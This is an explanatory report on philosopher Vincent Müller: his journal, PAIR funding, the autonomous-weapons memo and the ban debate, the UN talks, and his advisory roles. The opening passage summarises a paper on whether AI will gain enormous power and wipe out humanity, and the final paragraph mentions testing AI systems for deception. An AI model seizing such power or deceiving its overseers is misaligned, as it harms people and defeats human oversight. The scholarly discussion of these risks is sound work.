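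The society's journal, *Philosophy of AI*, dates from the same meeting, and Löhr and Müller edit it together. Neither authors nor readers pay. In *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* (Löhr 2025), Löhr argues that existing journals cover either more than AI or more than philosophy. The first volume has eleven articles besides the editorial. It opens with a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne on whether AI will wipe out humanity. They split the argument for doom into two premises: the first is that AI will gain enormous power, and the second is that humanity would not survive this. They call each way a premise could fail a "survival story", with its own difficulties and policy implications. Four commentaries follow, one of them by Dung, and then a reply.

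That is a substantial debate for a new journal, though many of the contributors already had ties to it. Cappelen and two other authors sit on its advisory board, and Dung is a PAIR affiliate. Together they wrote or co-wrote five of the eleven articles. New journals often begin this way, and reviewers do not see the authors' names. The journal has continued to publish, and in *New articles published!*, Löhr and Müller (2026) announced four more articles in July.

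In *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Leeds describes a project that ran from September 2018 to May 2019 with money from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust, and gives the handbook's publication as its impact. In August 2026, Müller's *Terse CV* still listed the handbook as forthcoming, along with the book on whether machines can think. These were the two projects he had meant to finish with the Humboldt money. The Springer volume of 2026 has a similar title but is a separate book.

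Müller's organising still helped him win the 2025 Covey Award from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). IACAP's *2025 Covey Award Winner* cites both his scholarship on ethics, computation and cognition and his "sustained role in leading and organizing the philosophical community". He had organised one of the association's conferences, in Thessaloniki in 2014, so the board knew this side of his work firsthand.

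### AI ethics in Germany and the money after 2027

Around the time of the prize ceremony, Müller said that AI ethics had been "virtually non-existent in Germany until a few years ago". This was an exaggeration, since a federal ethics commission had published rules for automated driving in 2017, and the Technical University of Munich had founded an Institute for Ethics in AI in 2019 with money from Facebook. His claim is more plausible if he meant philosophy departments. LMU Munich's *Current projects, research grants, and funding* lists research groups on the ethics of AI governance and on machine learning and knowledge, but both began in 2023. PAIR was early in the German expansion but not alone, and Löhr describes similar growth in philosophy departments around the world.

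Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the London School of Economics (LSE) has received $5.3 million for a new Global Priorities Research Group, an amount comparable to the €5 million from the Humboldt Foundation and FAU. The LSE money comes from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, whereas the Humboldt money comes from the German government. The LSE group will concentrate on the largest challenges from transformative AI, a narrower focus than PAIR's, and was hiring post-docs in October 2026.

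PAIR's own prospects are less clear. Müller's chair is permanent, but his staff's jobs are not. PAIR and Müller both give 2027 as the end of the Humboldt grant. PAIR's job advertisement *Director of Research* (2023) put the date around September 2028 and said that permanent employment would depend on the funding after that. FAU may have hoped to spread the money over a longer period. The two new doctoral contracts run for three years, so if they began in October 2026 they will outlast the grant on either date, and someone must have agreed to pay for them. PAIR's *Visiting Fellowships* invites applications for both semesters of 2027 but warns that "funding is not assured yet". The cluster and the biomedicine master's both run until 2032, but PAIR has not announced a grant to replace the Humboldt money.

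## Policy advice: the texts Müller wrote or signed and the bodies he served on

Müller's clearest policy text is *Killer Robots: Regulate, don't ban* (2014), a four-page Blavatnik School of Government memo on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. Müller, who had been a conscientious objector, wrote it with Thomas Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines officer. The memo was for a meeting of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss limits on particular kinds of weapon. The Blavatnik School of Government (2014) announced it on 10 November, the day the meeting opened, which was late to change a government's position because diplomats normally arrive with instructions.

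### The argument for regulation

Some of these weapons were already in service. The Phalanx gun on warships finds and shoots at incoming missiles according to criteria that its operator sets, and it would be useless if a person had to approve each shot. Simpson and Müller expected far more capable systems to become widespread within "years rather than decades", and they thought this could save lives. Other things being equal, they argue, an army that fails to develop such weapons is negligent, much like one that sends infantry out without helmets. Machines also keep digital records, which would help convict people of war crimes.

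Machines will sometimes kill the wrong people, though, and someone has to be responsible. Simpson and Müller suggest dividing responsibility as countries do for medicines. A company tests a drug, a public body licenses it, and a doctor prescribes it according to the guidelines. If a patient then suffers a known side effect, neither the company nor the doctor is responsible, and the licensing body answers for whether the drug does more good than harm. The company is still liable for a faulty batch or a missing warning. For weapons, the engineers correspond to the company, the armed forces to the doctor, and the government to the licensing body.

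The incentives are different, however, as Simpson and Müller recognise. A drug regulator protects its own citizens. A country at war gains from weapons that keep its soldiers safe, but the civilians at risk are mostly foreign, so it has little reason of its own to insist on accuracy. (At the extreme, its robots could shoot everything that moves and still hit the enemy.) Simpson and Müller therefore call weapons that spare civilians an international public good: everyone has reason to want all countries to use them, but no country gains from its own compliance. War-crimes law already deals with this kind of problem, so they would extend it to the new weapons. They make five recommendations:

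1. An international agency should set technical standards for how reliably the weapons tell combatants from civilians and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military aim.
2. National bodies should license the weapons and control the manufacturers, perhaps as an extra task for the regulators of driverless cars and other civilian robots.
3. War-crimes law should cover anyone who distributes a substandard weapon, or who uses one maliciously or with culpable negligence.
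4. Governments should permit distribution only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than human soldiers would when pursuing the same targets.
5. Armed forces should use the weapons to kill only for a compelling military reason: the fighting is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the link to a human operator may fail.

The fifth recommendation considerably weakens the argument about saving lives. In explaining it, Simpson and Müller point out that a remote-controlled drone protects an army's own soldiers just as well as an autonomous one. The safety of soldiers is therefore a reason to use drones in general, and autonomy needs a separate justification.

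Enforcement is a bigger problem. Simpson and Müller would leave prosecutions to national courts, with the International Criminal Court as a backstop. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller (2016) expects the United States, China and Russia to acquire the weapons first. None of the three is a member of the court, so it could try their soldiers only in limited circumstances.

### The argument for a ban

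The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a highly autonomous weapon does. Suppose one bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers built it to learn and act in ways they cannot predict, so they did not control the outcome. Its commander is like an officer whose subordinate has disobeyed an order. Punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

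Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. A child may be too young to blame, but that does not excuse the adults who gave him a gun. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for the killings by the children his militia abducted and armed. In the same way, generals and politicians who send out a robot that is not competent to fight lawfully are responsible for what it does.

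This is a good answer for reckless deployment. When everyone has been careful, Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. If a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps away a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money. They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". Any tolerance for error is harder to justify in a weapon, because the civilians at risk never agreed to it and the benefit seems to go to the other side's soldiers.

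Simpson and Müller's answer depends on how a policy spreads risk. They take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, and add two policies of their own, G and H:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
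| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is unfair because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of the rest. Under G, everyone is safer than before, although some gain more than others. H would be fairer still, but it is not available in war because robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers but cannot remove it for the other side's civilians. Killer robots can therefore be fair if they work like G, that is, if civilians face less risk from an army with robots than from an all-human army. Simpson and Müller add that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

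Their test assumes that the number of wars stays the same. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but tripled the number of wars, expected civilian deaths would rise by half, even though the robots would pass the test. Simpson and Müller call this kind of objection serious but do not resolve it. In his own paper, Müller accepts that killer robots make war more likely in the short run. He thinks the risk falls again once the other side has them too, and that they add little to the effect of remote-controlled drones. He also writes that cheap, easily available killer robots would certainly have bad consequences and that their spread is worth preventing. On his view, then, it would be hard to arrange the necessary outcome, in which the weapons spread far enough to restore the balance between rivals but no further.

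Campaigners also worry about this spread. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations, calls for a treaty before the weapons proliferate and the threat becomes irreversible. Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, answered a similar call from AI experts by recommending serious investment in arms control. But none of the memo's five recommendations limits who may buy a weapon that meets the standard, so the campaigners have the stronger argument here.

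The objection from human dignity would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, grants that autonomous weapons might be accurate enough in narrowly restricted settings, but he argues that using them fails to respect the enemy's humanity. His argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. He concedes that if the robot is only a tool, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, though he thinks even this supports a ban. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the difference from accepted weapons is illusory. Simpson and Müller had already predicted that the convention would change, as it did with artillery, and that people would get used to robots as they got used to self-checkout tills. They may be right, but a ban that kept the weapons rare could prevent this.

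Simpson and Müller wrote only about war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the case against autonomous weapons to policing, where human rights law applies even in peacetime. A licence based on the laws of war would not resolve that objection.

Simpson and Müller are closer to Stop Killer Robots than the memo's subtitle suggests. The campaign would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. Simpson and Müller's most plausible example is a robot that attacks tanks, which have a distinctive heat signature, and the campaign's treaty might allow some robots of that kind. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a weapon should be judged by whether it puts civilians at less risk than soldiers would, as Simpson and Müller propose, or by whether a human controls it. The partial agreement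 is not evidence that Müller persuaded anyone, since the International Committee of the Red Cross has also called for a mix of prohibitions and regulation.

Philosophers have at least taken up the argument about responsibility. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a Blog of the APA post supporting the weapons, cites Simpson and Müller for the idea that blame falls on different people in different cases.

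### The UN talks and the 2020 target

Simpson and Müller thought that governments could and should put the basic rules in place by 2020. Governments have still not done so. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last night of the talks, and that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was also gone by 3:30 in the morning.

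The memo has had no traceable effect on international law, because the states in Geneva have not agreed on any rules for autonomous weapons, let alone a standards agency or licences. It also cannot have prompted the US directive on these weapons, which dates from 2012.

Simpson and Müller's forecast was too early. Twelve years after the memo, drones able to strike on their own are not in widespread use, though activists report that they have appeared in some conflicts. Their account of the incentives has proved more accurate. Russia and the United States, which are both developing AI weapons, resisted binding rules, and they would presumably have resisted an international licensing system too. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block such a system. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. States agreed that ban outside the convention,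 and Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on AI weapons will now have to do the same.

### The Humboldt Professors' seven recommendations

Müller and other Humboldt Professors for AI sent the German government advice in 2023, most of it about money. The professors approved it unanimously at a summit in Aachen on 27 and 28 September, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023). They asked for AI spending on the scale of the United States and China, for dedicated computing centres, and for national funding of AI projects that the European Research Council rates highly but cannot afford. They also wanted an advisory body close to a minister, further Humboldt Professorships for AI with more non-German candidates, and a broad view of what counts as AI research. They suggested that the government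 take advice from the Humboldt Professors as well.

The professors mentioned ethics only in their request for a broad view, as one of several fields that they said should be funded alongside computer science. This request for research money would not oblige anyone to build or use AI differently. They made no recommendation about regulation, although the EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

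Two of the recommendations serve the signatories' interests fairly directly. One would make them government advisers, and another would continue the programme that created their chairs, though that would benefit future colleagues more than them. Most of the other recommendations would bring money to their field. The advice may still be good, but the government would have noticed that it came from people whose awards its own research ministry funds.

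Müller's part in the joint statement is unclear. His employer, FAU, calls him "one of the initiators" in *AI recommendations for the German government*. In the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *How Germany can become competitive in the international AI arena*, the organisers name Holger Hoos and Aimee van Wynsberghe as hosts and do not mention Müller. Both accounts can be true, since someone other than the summit's hosts could have proposed the statement. The foundation's document lists 20 names and FAU's lists 19, but neither shows who drafted which point. The mention of ethics may not be Müller's, because van Wynsberghe is also an ethicist.

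Hoos hoped for a good response from the government. He also told FAU that the government had announced investments in AI a few weeks earlier. Higher spending after the summit would therefore not show that ministers had listened. The influence of the proposal about European Research Council applications would be easier to trace, because it is specific enough that a matching German scheme would suggest the idea came from Aachen. The signatures and press releases show only that the professors gave the advice.

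### The encyclopedia article

Müller's article on the ethics of AI and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, first published in 2020, is a survey that includes a short discussion of policy. He argues that governments had by then produced many reports and slogans about trustworthy or human-centred AI but very little actual policy. He warns that companies, armed forces and some public bodies may talk about ethics to protect their image while carrying on as before, and that powerful interests may leave regulation ineffective. He also cautions ethicists against overestimating new threats and underestimating existing law, such as product liability.

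His treatment of weapons is more cautious than the memo's. He still mentions the argument that robots could make war less terrible, but he suggests the main threat may come from asymmetric conflicts and non-state users, including criminals. This is close to the campaigners' worry about proliferation.

In the article, Müller summarises the 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI by the European Commission's expert group. EU officials could have drawn on those guidelines directly, so similar wording in a later EU text would not show that the article had influenced it.

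### Advisory posts and EU projects

The records of Müller's expert posts contain little about what he did in them. He describes himself as one of 32 experts on GPAI, the intergovernmental partnership on AI. GPAI had well over 100 experts in its working groups, so he probably means the members of one group. The OECD profile *Vincent Müller* also lists him in the organisation's wider network of AI experts. The profile's "GPAI" label is weak evidence of his earlier service, because GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024.

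He has also chaired a group on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues at euRobotics, an association of European robotics companies and researchers. This post may have brought him closer to engineers than his OECD work did. His CV still lists it as current, but his OECD profile lists it as a former post. Neither credits him with a particular guideline or recommendation.

The three EU projects are better documented, at least financially. The sums and roles below come from his CV:

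| Project | Purpose | Total funding | His university's share | His role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INBOTS (2018–20) | Debate and advice on robots that interact with people | €3 million | €112,000 (Leeds) | Principal investigator |
| AI4EU (2019–21) | A shared European platform for AI tools and data | €20 million | €141,000 (Leeds) | Co-investigator |
| popAI (2021–23) | Ethics and public acceptance of AI in policing | €1.6 million | €88,000 (Eindhoven) | Principal investigator |

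"Principal investigator" here probably means that he led his own university's part, since he calls himself "Coordinator & PI" only for the EUCog networks. The budget shares were small: about 4 per cent of INBOTS, less than 1 per cent of AI4EU and between 5 and 6 per cent of popAI. Ethics work costs less than building software, so a small budget could still pay for a useful contribution. With shares this small, however, it would be unreasonable to credit him with a consortium's report or recommendation unless his name is on it.

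Müller also has a less direct link to policy through Charlotte Stix, whose Eindhoven doctorate on ethical theory for AI policy he supervised from 2019 to 2023. Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its guidelines on trustworthy AI in April 2019. She began her doctorate that year, so Müller's supervision can hardly have shaped the guidelines. It may have shaped her later work, which includes AI governance at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception. But Müller may have learned as much from her about EU policymaking, which she knew from the inside, as he taught her about ethics.
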